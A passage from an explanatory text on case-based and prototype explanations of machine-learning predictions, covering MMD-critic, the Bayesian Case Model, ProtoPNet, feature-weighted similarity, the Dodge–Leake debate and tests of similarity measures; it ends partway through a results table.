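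A selection method can also give rare cases more weight without a separate set of criticisms. *UniPROT*, a newer method, does this by giving every prototype equal weight. In tests on unbalanced data, it represented minority classes better without losing accuracy on the majority.

MMD-critic does not decide which features are relevant. The usual kernel uses plain Euclidean distance, so units and irrelevant features can distort it just as they distort a nearest-neighbour search. For the dog pictures, the researchers avoided comparing raw pixels by first converting each picture into 2,048 numbers with a neural network, but the network then determined what counted as similar. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo left the effect of kernel choice to future work and suggested using model-dependent kernels to evaluate models.

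### The Bayesian Case Model: a prototype with its relevant features

A prototype can be a good example in only some respects. Someone who likes the same horror films as you is a useful guide to horror films, even if you disagree about cartoons. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) uses this example to motivate a method that learns a prototype for each cluster of cases, along with the features that matter for that cluster.

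The model describes how the data could have arisen. Each cluster has a prototype, which is a real case from the data, and a list of yes-or-no indicators showing which features are important. Cases in the cluster usually have the same values as the prototype for important features but can have any value for the others. A constant *c* controls how closely cases match the prototype on important features. In the paper's illustration with cartoon faces, *c* is 50, so the prototype's value of an important feature gets a weight of 51 and every other value a weight of 1. If a face can be green, orange or blue and the prototype is green, the average probability that a face in the cluster is green is 51/53, or 96 per cent, when colour is important and a third when it is unimportant.

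The program infers the clusters from the data. It starts with random assignments and repeatedly redraws each unknown (which cluster a feature value came from, which case is the prototype, which features matter) according to how probable each option is given everything else. Someone must set the number of clusters in advance, although according to the paper an extension could avoid this.

Matching is also more flexible than in the previous methods, because each feature of a case can come from a different prototype, so the case does not have to belong to one cluster. For example, the horror films in a film fan's profile might come from one typical viewer and the action films from another.

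In a collection of recipes, the model found a cluster whose prototype was called "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato. A reader who sees these ingredients marked on the prototype knows what makes other recipes similar to it. For handwritten digits, the important features included places with no ink. For example, the absence of a loop on the left helps tell a 7 from a 9.

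Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each participant assigned 16 recipes, described only by their ingredients, to clusters. Participants saw each cluster as the ingredients of its prototype for half of the questions, and as its most typical ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method for finding topics in text, for the other half. They got 85.9 per cent right with the prototypes and 71.3 per cent with the typical ingredients. They took about the same time with both and did not report a clear preference for either.

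Participants in the study did not see which ingredients were important, so the study did not test the most distinctive part of the method. Its results support showing a whole, coherent example instead of a list of common features, but they do not show whether marking the relevant features helps. The model infers relevance from patterns in the data, without access to another model's predictions or the recipient's opinion, although a later interactive version lets people change the prototypes and the important features.

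### ProtoPNet: learned parts of images

In the methods described so far, prototypes are whole cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a neural network whose prototypes are parts of images. It might classify a bird as a white pelican because one patch of the picture looks like the beak of a pelican in the training data and another looks like a pelican's neck. Unlike a twin system, ProtoPNet computes its prediction from these matches, so it doesn't need a separate search for examples afterwards.

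The first layers of ProtoPNet turn an image into a grid of latent representations, one for each region. Each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. The network computes the squared Euclidean distance between the prototype and every cell of the grid, and keeps the smallest, *d*. It then converts this distance into a similarity score, as Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) set out in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*:

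$$g=\log\left(\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}\right)$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The score rises steeply for very close matches. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 10 gives a score of 0.10, a distance of 1 gives 0.69, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.40 and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.61.

To get the total for class *c*, the network multiplies each similarity score by a learned weight and adds up the results:

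$$\text{score}_c=\sum_j v_{c,j}\,g_j$$

A final step turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose the pelican and gull classes have three prototypes each, all with a weight of 1 for their own class and 0 for the other. The distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 1 for the pelican's prototypes, and 0.01, 10 and 10 for the gull's. The totals are 5.49 and 4.80, which gives the pelican a probability of 67 per cent. The gull's total comes almost entirely from one very close match, yet it is nearly as high as the pelican's total from two good matches and a moderate one.

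Training cycles through three steps. The first adjusts the early layers and the prototypes so that the network classifies images correctly and places patches close to prototypes of their own class and far from those of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest patch in a real training image, so that the recipient can be shown that patch. The third adjusts the weights in the final sum. The original version learns ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for a standard collection of images of 200 bird species.

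This design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on the tasks Chen and colleagues tested. On a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet came within three percentage points of comparable networks without prototypes, and three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4 per cent.

### Patches that match but do not look alike

The recipient sees two patches and a score, and has to work out what the patches have in common. *This looks like what* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 papers on part-prototype models, most of them about images, and found that the main concern was the quality and number of prototypes.

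Mismatches occur partly because the network compares latent representations, and its training does not require patches with similar representations to look similar to a person. The distance between two representations also combines colour, shape and texture into a single number, so even when a match looks sensible, the score does not show which of them was responsible. For example, a pelican prototype could stand for a white neck, an orange beak or the shape of the beak.

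Displaying prototypes as rectangular patches creates further problems. A patch usually contains several things, so people may pick out the one they expected to matter. The rectangle may also not line up with the part of the image that produced the match. Some prototypes show background, which doesn't help a person who wants to know about the bird but may show a developer that the model has learned a shortcut. Elhadri and colleagues also report that many prototypes are redundant, and that training the same model again can produce different ones.

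Nauta and colleagues try to name the shared property by altering the image. They make versions of it with lower contrast, weaker colours, different hues, distorted shapes or blurred texture, and run each through ProtoPNet. The importance of a property is the drop in the similarity score:

$$\phi_{\text{hue}}=g_{\text{original}}-g_{\text{hue changed}}$$

If a blue bird still matches the prototype nearly as well after the program turns it purple, hue mattered little to the match. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the drops in similarity from such changes over all training images, giving more weight to images that match the prototype well. Without this weighting, the many images that lack the relevant beak or wing would make every property seem unimportant.

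In one example, ProtoPNet matched a green patch with a dotted pattern, taken from a picture of a spotted catbird, to a patch of a different colour from another species. A person would probably look for something green and find the match absurd, but the test showed that the match was based on texture, contrast and shape, not hue.

The scores cover only the five properties that the researchers chose, and these are hard to separate, since warping an image to change its shapes disturbs its texture too. The scores' relative sizes also depend on how strongly each property is altered. If the blur is heavy and the change in hue is slight, texture could seem more important than it is.

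Elhadri and colleagues describe several alternatives. A system can show many patches for the same prototype, but people still have to guess what the patches have in common. It can learn separate prototypes for colour and for shape and texture, which reduces the ambiguity in the model itself. It can also use a vision-language model to describe the match in words. The description is easy to read but may not be faithful, because it reflects the features the vision-language model detects rather than those the prototype network used. In other work, people rate or remove prototypes and the network learns from their feedback, though this can lower accuracy when the features that help the network differ from those people expect.

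### Alike parts: marking what matters in a table

Similarly, in tabular data, a prototype with 30 features is hard to compare with a query, and most of the features may be irrelevant to the prediction. In *This part looks alike this*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) propose marking "alike parts", the features that are important for both the prototype and the query.

They first compute a feature attribution for the query and for its nearest prototype with SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features. They then square each score, divide it by the sum of the squares for that case, and multiply the two results:

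$$w_l=\frac{\phi_l(x)^2}{\sum_k \phi_k(x)^2}\times\frac{\phi_l(p)^2}{\sum_k \phi_k(p)^2}$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the score of feature *l* for query *x*, and $\phi_l(p)$ is its score for prototype *p*. The program marks every feature whose weight is above average. The next table applies the formula to the paper's scores for two apples.

| Feature | Score, query | Score, prototype | Share, query | Share, prototype | Weight |
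|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | 3.65 | 3.16 | 49% | 48% | 0.234 |
| Sweetness | −1.72 | −3.07 | 11% | 45% | 0.049 |
| Size | −2.77 | −0.97 | 28% | 4% | 0.013 |
| Crunchiness | 1.38 | 0.00 | 7% | 0% | 0.000 |
| Weight of apple | −1.08 | −0.20 | 4% | 0% | 0.000 |
| Acidity | 0.31 | −0.52 | 0% | 1% | 0.000 |
| Juiciness | 0.19 | −0.52 | 0% | 1% | 0.000 |

The average weight is 0.042, so the formula marks ripeness and sweetness. The paper's table also marks size, and its weights do not follow from the formula.

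The formula compares how much each feature matters and ignores its value, so the word "alike" can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the query is a 36-year-old with a glucose reading of 102, and the prototype is a 51-year-old with a reading of 125. The method marks age and glucose as alike but not blood pressure, even though the two people's blood pressures, 82 and 86, are much closer. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature could count as alike even if it raised the prediction for one case and lowered it for the other.

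Karolczak and Stefanowski also use the weights when selecting prototypes. They add a term to the *k*-medoids objective:

$$f(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P}\left(d(x_i,p)+\beta\sum_l w_l(x_i,p)\right)$$

The number β sets the weight of the new term, which is meant to produce prototypes that rely on a wider range of features. Since the program minimises the total, the term penalises a prototype for relying on the same features as the cases it represents. That seems to work against the marking step, which needs shared important features. Yet the paper reports that the similarity in importance tended to rise with β, though not steadily, and the formula alone doesn't explain why.

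The models explained in the experiments are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The distance *d* between two cases is the share of trees that put them in different end branches, or leaves. In a three-tree example from Karolczak's slides *Explainable AI*, two cases that share a leaf in two of the trees are 1/3 apart. Because this distance comes from the model, features that the trees never use don't affect it.

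Karolczak and Stefanowski tested three selection algorithms on six datasets covering Australian weather, breast cancer, diabetes, airline passengers' satisfaction, apples and wine. In the 2025 paper, they measured how accurately the nearest prototype classified test cases. In *Alike Parts* (2026), they repeated the comparison with more thorough tuning and measured fidelity, which is how often the nearest prototype gave the same class as the random forest. They also tried a second attribution method, Tree Interpreter. The table gives averages over the six datasets, in per cent.

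| Selection algorithm | Accuracy 2025, without new term | Accuracy 2025, with it | Fidelity 2026, without | Fidelity 2026, SHAP | Fidelity 2026, Tree Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PETE | 50.8 | 69.2 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| G-KM | 76.8 | 81.7 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| SM-A | 51.4 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.2 |

In 2025, the new term improved accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset and algorithm, sometimes by a lot. But some of the original algorithms had done very badly. SM-A, for example, was right on only 34 per cent of the breast cancer cases, when guessing between the two classes would get about half. Adding β also gave the new version one more setting to tune.

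After the tuning in 2026, most of the advantage disappeared. With SHAP, fidelity rose in seven combinations, fell in eight and stayed the same in three. The paper reports a positive trend with a p-value of about 0.068, but this comes from comparing only the best result for each dataset, where the new term brought four gains and two ties. The best result with the term came from six attempts per dataset, and the best without it from three. On this evidence, the term can make the prototypes rely on more varied features without much loss of fidelity for two of the algorithms, but it doesn't reliably improve fidelity, and it lowered fidelity with SM-A.

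Neither paper tested the method on people. The abstract of the 2025 paper states that the method improves users' comprehension, but the experiments measure only the prototypes and their predictions. The 2026 paper calls the benefit to users a hypothesis and leaves testing it to future studies.

Both papers derive their weights from the model, so the recipient has no influence on which features the method marks. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that the features marked in the diabetes example, including age and family history, agree with medical knowledge, but they make this comparison after the method has chosen the features.

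Karolczak's slides also describe a colleague who saw a model's importance scores, said they made no sense and asked for a better model. A week later, Karolczak showed the colleague scores for the same model from a different attribution method, and the colleague was happy to go ahead with the model. The colleague was judging the model by whether the scores matched expectations.

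## The argument for weighting similarity by what the recipient finds relevant

Most of the methods described so far take their feature weights from the model or the data. The argument for taking them from the recipient instead goes roughly like this:

1. Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so a similarity measure must count some features more than others.
2. How much a feature should count depends on who is comparing the cases, and why.
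3. A similar case explains little to a recipient who cannot see why it is similar.
4. Recipients reason from the case towards a goal of their own, such as deciding whether to grant a loan.
5. So the features that the recipient finds most relevant to that goal should get the largest weights.

Statements 1 to 4 are fairly easy to defend. The conclusion is harder, because it follows for some goals and not for others.

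### Why similarity depends on who is comparing

In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", the philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020) argues that calling two things similar means little until someone adds in what respect. Any two things share some properties but never all of them. Counting the shared properties doesn't help either. If belonging to any group of objects counts as a property, then in a world of three objects every pair shares exactly two properties, membership of that pair and of the whole trio. With *n* objects, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties, so by this count no pair is more similar than any other.

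Hahn and Chater (1998) illustrate the problem in *Understanding Similarity* with a plum and a lawnmower, which both weigh less than 100 kilos, less than 101 kilos, and so on without end. A bank's records contain a limited number of properties only because somebody has already decided what to record.

Counting only the important properties would break the tie, but Goodman adds that importance depends on context and on people's interests. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may compare suitcases by shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares mostly about their weight and the owner about their destination and labels. One person's judgement can also change with the circumstances. If one glass holds water, another holds colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with red vegetable dye, the two colourless liquids seem most alike, but a thirsty person will group the two glasses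 of water together.

One difficulty for the argument is that people may be wrong about what is relevant to their goal. In the glasses example, a thirsty person who did not know what was in the glasses might choose by colour and drink the acid.

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, turned the idea of similarity in certain respects into a formula called the contrast model. It treats each case as a set of features. If *A* is the set for case *a* and *B* the set for case *b*, their similarity is

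$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The three terms cover the features that both cases have, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, so it serves the same purpose as the feature weights. The numbers θ, α and β set how much shared features count relative to differences.

Suppose a loan applicant has a past bankruptcy and owns a home. Past applicant F has both of these features, but also a student loan and a second job. Past applicant G has only the bankruptcy. If every feature counts equally, F differs from the applicant on two features and G on one, so G is closer by an ordinary distance measure. But if each shared feature adds 1 to the score and each differing feature subtracts 0.5 (θ = 1, α = β = 0.5), F scores 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 and G scores 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so F is more similar. Two loan officers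 could therefore agree on the importance of every feature and still want different precedents, if one looks for what applicants share and the other for how they differ.

Tversky found that the wording of the question affects this balance. In one group, 67 per cent judged West and East Germany to be more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose the Germanies. Tversky suggested that people pay more attention to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, and that they could think of more features of the Germanies, both shared and distinctive, because they knew those countries better.

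Tversky also reported that the available options change the weights. When people were asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. But Norway may simply have drawn choices away from Sweden. The two Nordic countries together got 40 per cent, not far below the 49 per cent Sweden got alone.

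Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated these studies with larger samples and a preregistered plan. Using Tversky's method, they found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points. When they had people rank all the options, which prevents vote-splitting, they found no sign of an effect. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a register of replications, gives the remaining effect as 0.41 per cent, which is not statistically significant.

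The argument depends on people with different goals weighing features differently, as the pilot and the owner do, not on an extra option shifting everyone's weights.

### Who has drawn the conclusion, and when it holds

Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, come closest to stating the conclusion. They propose collecting information about the recipient and using it to choose the features or examples in an explanation. For instance, a system that explains a diagnosis to a paediatrician might show cases of children rather than adults. In a distance formula, this would mean giving the patient's age a large weight, though they present it as a choice of examples and not as a rule for setting weights.

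Hahn and Chater make a stronger claim about law. They hold that a legal system of this kind must judge similarity on principles like those lawyers use, and they contrast law with uses such as aluminium die casting. But their reason is that the system should decide new cases as a lawyer would, which is a different task from explaining a decision that another model has already made.

In its design guidance, Microsoft asks developers to consider which dimensions of similarity to illustrate, and lists criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall. Some systems let users decide how much each dimension counts. *Contribution of Case Based Reasoning in the Exploitation of Return of Experience* (2012) describes a tool for studying railway accidents in which the user can set the weight of each attribute before searching for similar accidents. If two of three attributes match perfectly and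 the third does not match at all, an earlier accident is 66 per cent similar with equal weights. Doubling the weight of the mismatched attribute would lower this to 50 per cent.

Whether the recipient should set the weights depends on what they want to find out. If a loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay, the officer's experience can help identify which features matter, and past applicants who match on those features are some evidence of what will happen. But if the officer wants to know why the model predicted default, the relevant features are the ones the model uses. The officer may be asking because they don't know which features those are, and a search using the officer's own weights would then mostly return examples that reflect the officer's assumptions.

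Hüllermeier says that people will hardly accept a precedent whose similarity they cannot understand. This is a good reason not to show unexplained neighbours, but it does not settle how to weight similarity either. A system could match cases on features the recipient already considers relevant, or it could keep the model's weights and tell the recipient which features counted.

Even a visible resemblance may not be enough. Hüllermeier gives the example of a journal's manager who learns that the journal is rated B because a similar journal is also rated B. The manager may still wonder whether the remaining difference between the two is big enough to deserve an A. Showing two other journals that differ by 100 articles a year, one rated A and the other B, might help more if the same difference separates the manager's journal from one rated A. Changing the weights can't settle the manager's question,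 because it is about how large a difference has to be.

### Dodge's case against similar cases, and Leake's reply

Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues against explaining predictions by similar cases unless the model is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier or something like it, because only then do the neighbours account for the prediction. Dodge also cites several user studies in which people disliked such explanations, and raises objections about distance, the strength of the evidence and access to data.

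Dodge objects that the same distance can mean different things. A case at a distance of 0.5 from the query may be sure to get the same prediction if the query is far from the model's decision boundary, but may get the opposite prediction if the query is near it. The recorded features are also incomplete. A car insurer may know how far someone drives but not how much they drink or how willing they are to take risks, and adding a missing feature can change which case is nearest.

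If the weights come from the recipient, a recipient who dismisses a feature that affects the outcome removes it from the search, which creates the problem that Dodge describes. And a recipient who rightly thinks that drinking matters cannot give it any weight if the insurer never recorded it.

Dodge also argues that a similar case is weak evidence for a strong claim, and that some explanations give evidence against the prediction they are meant to support. In earlier work, Dodge and colleagues explained predictions about reoffending by reporting what had happened to people in the training data with identical features. For 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted outcome. Better weights could not have fixed this, because identical cases are at distance zero whatever the weights.

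Finally, the system needs access to its training data and permission to show it. Removing names may not make the data anonymous, since a combination of details such as gender, birth date and location can identify someone.

Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replies that such explanations work only for tasks where similar problems tend to have similar solutions. Leake thinks that car insurance, which featured in one of the studies Dodge cites, is a poor test because accidents are partly a matter of chance, and that house valuation would be a better one. Leake accepts that distance can be misleading, but notes that researchers have found workable features for many fields and that a system can explain its similarity measure. Leake also agrees that there has been too little research on privacy, but adds that other kinds of explanation can reveal confidential information too, such as a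 company's trade secrets.

Leake then distinguishes four variants by whether the search is coupled to the model's reasoning (C) and whether the system explains why the case is relevant (R).

| Variant | Coupled to the model | Relevance explained | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBE₀ | No | No | Trust in an answer |
| CBE_C | Yes | No | Trust in an answer or in the system |
| CBE_R | No | Yes | Trust in an answer |
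| CBE_CR | Yes | Yes | Trust in an answer or in the system |

Twin systems are an example of CBE_C. A search that uses only the recipient's weights is CBE₀, or CBE_R if the system also explains the match. Leake's account therefore implies that such a search can help a loan officer judge whether a prediction is right, but gives no grounds for trusting the model with the next applicant.

Dodge and Leake disagree less than their titles suggest. Both deny that a case unconnected with the model's reasoning can explain that reasoning, but they differ over whether such a case is still worth showing. Leake's answer seems better for the officer who wants to know if the applicant will repay, since a good precedent is useful evidence even if it played no part in the model's reasoning. But Leake may go too far in holding that all four variants are sufficient for trust in an answer, because a case supports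 an answer only if cases similar by the chosen measure tend to have similar outcomes.

Leake also holds that good explanations by cases must support the recipient's own case-based reasoning and goals, and that these goals affect which cases are relevant. Statement 4 of the argument is based on this view, which supports choosing cases with the recipient in mind. But a recipient whose goal is to check the model needs cases coupled to the model.

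### Persuasion, error and disagreement

Examples chosen to suit the recipient may persuade them without reflecting how the model decides. Jin and colleagues found that people who saw similar cases compared them and made up a decision process for the AI, although the cases did not reveal one. If the cases match on the features the recipient cares about, the recipient will probably assume that the model uses those features too.

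The best evidence of the danger comes from a study of rules instead of examples. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. They generated simpler rules that imitated its predictions but left out race and gender, and favoured features users expected to see, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules as when they saw the classifier itself.

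The method divides features into those that users want, those they don't mind and those they consider unacceptable. It removes every rule that mentions an unacceptable feature, then searches for the rules with the best total score for simplicity, agreement with the classifier and coverage of the wanted features. The remaining rules can still agree with the classifier because features are correlated, so other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that rules can agree with a classifier on every case and still mislead people about it.

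Weighting features by what the recipient finds relevant is uncomfortably close to this method, because it gives large weights to the features the recipient wants to see and small weights to the rest. Still, Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, and an example can contain information that a rule omits. Suppose an expert gives race no weight, and the search finds two defendants who are almost identical on everything else but differ in race and in the model's prediction. That pair could expose the model's bias, but the bias would stay hidden if the system showed only cases with the same prediction or left race out of the table.

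The reply to the worry about persuasion is therefore to limit the claims made about the example. It is accurate to call it "the closest past applicant by the features you consider important", but inaccurate to say that "the model refused this applicant because of a similar past case".

Recipients may also choose the wrong features, or ones that the law forbids. If an officer thinks that long service in one job is the best sign of a safe borrower, but it is unrelated to repayment, the officer will learn almost nothing from the outcome of a case that matches on job history. Based on Leake's condition, the bank could test the officer's weights by using them to predict the outcomes of past loans from their nearest neighbours, and comparing the accuracy with that of other weights. If the officer's weights predict poorly, the bank has a reason to tell the officer before using them.

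If a feature is unlawful to use, the bank can fix its weight at zero whatever the recipient wants. The feature then can't influence the search directly, but other features correlated with it may still do so indirectly. The model is also unchanged, so a zero weight in the explanation doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

Sometimes the recipient most needs to hear about a feature they had not considered. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) adds a penalty to the quantity that an explanation method minimises, so that the explanation can either stay within the user's knowledge or complement it. Let $A_e$ be the set of features in the explanation and $E$ the set the user knows about. The first option penalises the number of features in $A_e$ that are not in $E$, and the second penalises the number that are in both. A customer who asks how to get credit needs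 familiar, practical factors such as salary, while an experienced loan officer may learn more from unfamiliar ones. Relevant features can be unfamiliar, so a system that asks recipients only about what they already look at may leave out something they would have wanted to know.

Asking people for their weights is unreliable. They may mention a feature because it is easy to name, even if it hardly affects their judgement. Tversky compared several ways of predicting people's judgements of how similar pairs of vehicles were, using features that other people had listed. Counting every feature equally gave a correlation of 0.72 with the judgements. Giving more weight to features that more people had mentioned raised it to 0.87. Deriving the weights from the similarity judgements raised it to 0.94, though part of that increase was to be expected, because the weights were used to predict the same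 judgements they came from.

Bach and Mork (2021), in *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, encountered a related problem when they built health applications. The experts' knowledge was largely implicit, which made it hard to turn into a similarity measure. A similarity score also ranks cases without necessarily showing which features produced the ranking, so experts cannot easily tell what to correct.

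One reply is to infer the weights from what people do. Researchers can collect triplet judgements, where a person says which of two items is more like a third, and look for weights that reproduce the answers. But Goodman doubts that similarity measured in a laboratory carries over to ordinary life, since ordinary judgements have no standard set of conditions. Collecting the answers also takes effort, which Schneider and Handali list as a drawback of personalised explanations, along with the risk to the recipient's privacy.

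Hahn and Chater note another limit, which is that the better people know in advance which features matter and how to represent them, the less they need past cases. An officer who could state exact weights for every feature would be partway to a formula for deciding loans. Cases are most useful when the officer's knowledge is incomplete, which is also when the officer's weights are least certain.

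People can also disagree about which cases are similar. In the example of the two loan applicants, a modest difference in weights was enough to give two officers different precedents for the same decision. The same person may also weigh features differently from one task to the next. Chiappe (1998), in *Similarity, relevance, and the comparison process*, takes Goodman's argument to mean that similarity is a highly unstable relation and a poor basis for explaining other things.

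Equal weights would not remove the disagreement, because they also reflect an opinion about what matters. The bank could instead agree on one set of weights for each role, so that all loan officers see the same cases. This would treat applicants more consistently, but an officer who disagreed with the common weights would again see precedents that seem irrelevant.

### Four kinds of recipient

The people who receive explanations of a lending decision have different goals, and the argument is not equally good for all of them.

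The decision subject is the applicant, who may want to know, after being refused a loan, whether the bank treated them fairly or what they could change. Applicants have good reason to want a case that matches their own circumstances, but they also have an interest in precedents that favour them. Schneider and Handali suggest that explanations should be of equal quality for everyone. That would be hard to ensure if each applicant searched with their own weights, since some would find a close match and others would not. Applicants also have the least claim of any recipient to see other customers' records.

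The argument is strongest for the expert user, the loan officer, who has to make or approve a decision, knows the field and can tell whether a past case is a sensible comparison. Leake conjectures that people who are better at reasoning from cases in a field will find more kinds of case-based explanation useful. The main risk is that when the prediction agrees with a well-chosen precedent, the officer will take this as a sign that the model reasons as they do.

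A developer usually wants to know why the model made a mistake, so the model's own weighting of features should take priority. If the model relies on a feature that the developer thinks is irrelevant, that reliance may be the fault they are looking for, and weighting similarity by the developer's expectations could hide it.

An auditor, such as a regulator looking for discrimination, needs to compare the two. The auditor could give weight only to features that the bank may lawfully use, then search for the nearest applicant with a different prediction. If the two applicants differ mainly in gender, the auditor has reason to examine the model more closely. This would not prove discrimination because, as Dodge points out, a small and legitimate difference can change the prediction near the boundary.

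### Ways to compromise

The simplest compromise is to use the recipient's weights but search only among cases with the same prediction as the query. This avoids the confusion that Poché and colleagues expect when a neighbour has a different prediction. If the model predicts default for the query and for applicant A, but not for applicant B, the officer will see A rather than B however much weight they put on job history. But the model can make the same prediction for different reasons. The restriction can also hide the kind of self-refuting evidence that Dodge describes. If only two of the 20 nearest applicants have the same prediction as the query, an officer who is shown those two won't know about the other 18. The system could report the proportion alongside the examples.

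A system can also keep the model's weights and name the features that made the cases similar, as Karolczak and Stefanowski do by marking "alike parts". One participant in Jin and colleagues' study asked for a display like this, a table with the cases side by side and the important features highlighted. For applicant A, the table could show that the incomes are close, that the time in the job differs by 20 years and that the model gives time in the job little weight. An officer who thinks job history is decisive might still reject A as a precedent, but would know how their weighting differs from the model's.

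In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson studied how best to present a past case. Their 89 participants rated explanations for predictions of whether someone was over the drink-drive limit. A table of similarities and differences improved ratings of how good, convincing and trustworthy the explanations were. Adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome lowered all three ratings. The study supports naming the features, but it offers no evidence on whose weights to use, because every feature had the same weight. The lower trust was not necessarily a bad result, since about half of the predictions were wrong and the participants did not know which.

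Goodman would add that naming the features makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Once the officer knows that two applicants have nearly the same income, calling them similar in income adds nothing. The example still adds the outcome, which is that a real person with that income failed to repay.

An explanation could also show one neighbour for each set of weights. In the running example, the officer would see A, labelled as the closest by what the model relies on, and B, labelled as the closest by what the officer considers relevant. If their outcomes differed, the officer would know that the records support different outcomes depending on which features are given weight. If both searches found the same applicant, that would be reassuring. Microsoft's guidance similarly suggests using diverse examples to illustrate several dimensions of similarity. The officer would have more to read, however,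 and might be less confident, as in Gates and colleagues' study.

Finally, the system can mix the weights. With model-derived weights of 4 for income and 1 for years in the job, and recipient-derived weights of 1 and 4, the mixture is

$$w=L\,(4,1)+(1-L)\,(1,4)$$

where *L* runs from 0, which uses only the recipient's weights, to 1, which uses only the model's. After scaling, A differs from the query by 0.2 in income and 1.0 in years, and B by 0.9 and 0.1.

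| *L* | Weights (income, years in job) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 4.00 | 2.01 | 0.92 | B |
| 0.25 | 1.75, 3.25 | 1.82 | 1.20 | B |
| 0.50 | 2.50, 2.50 | 1.61 | 1.43 | B |
| 0.75 | 3.25, 1.75 | 1.37 | 1.63 | A |
| 1 | 4.00, 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.80 | A |

As before, the two distances are equal when the weight for income is about 1.29 (0.99/0.77) times the weight for years. Solving $(1+3L)/(4-3L)=0.99/0.77$ gives *L* ≈ 0.60, where the nearest case changes from B to A. An even mixture gives both features a weight of 2.5, so it ranks the applicants exactly as equal weights would and reflects neither of the two firm views it combines.

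With more applicants, the nearest one under the mixture can be someone who is not nearest under either set of weights. Suppose applicant H differs from the query by 0.5 in income and 0.45 in years. A is still nearest under the model's weights, at 1.08 against 1.10 for H, and B is still nearest under the officer's, at 0.92 against 1.03. But H is nearest under the mixture for every *L* between about 0.09 and 0.99. This may be sensible, because H is moderately close on both features, but it could also give the officer a precedent that reflects neither the model's weights nor their own priorities.

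The value of *L* is also hard to interpret. Multiplying all the model's weights by ten makes no difference when they are used alone, but in a mixture it lowers the value of *L* at which the result switches from B to A, from 0.60 to 0.13. Both sets of weights therefore need the same total before they are mixed, as they have here. Even then, somebody has to choose *L*, and an officer who sees only the resulting case cannot tell whether values of 0.5 and 0.7 would have produced different cases.

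## Computational tests of similarity measures

A program can detect some faults in a similarity measure without human participants. It can check whether the examples change when the model changes, whether they have the class the model predicted, and whether the same few odd cases appear for unrelated queries. These checks can rule out a measure, but passing them doesn't show that a measure helps anyone.

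### Three minimum requirements

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three tests as minimum requirements for similarity measures. The model randomization test concerns faithfulness. It ranks all the training cases by similarity to each query, once using the trained model and once using an untrained copy with random parameters, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the measure does not depend on the model, and a correlation near 0 means that it does.

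The other two tests concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the most similar training case must have the class that the model predicted for the query. If a system justified the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog, people might reject the prediction even when it was right. For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly sort the original classes into two new ones, A and B, and train the model to tell A from B. Class A might contain cats, ships and frogs. If the query is a cat, the most similar training case must be another cat; a ship would fail the test even though it is also in class A.

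Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 measures on six datasets of images, texts and tables. Nine measures apply Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product to the inputs, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers. The dot product multiplies the corresponding numbers in two lists and adds the products. The other five measures use gradients. The gradient for a case has one number for each model parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the model's loss (its error) on the case. Two cases have similar gradients if training on them would change the parameters in similar ways.

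The table shows nine of the 14 measures. The scores are the share of queries that passed, averaged over datasets and models.

| Measure | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
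| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
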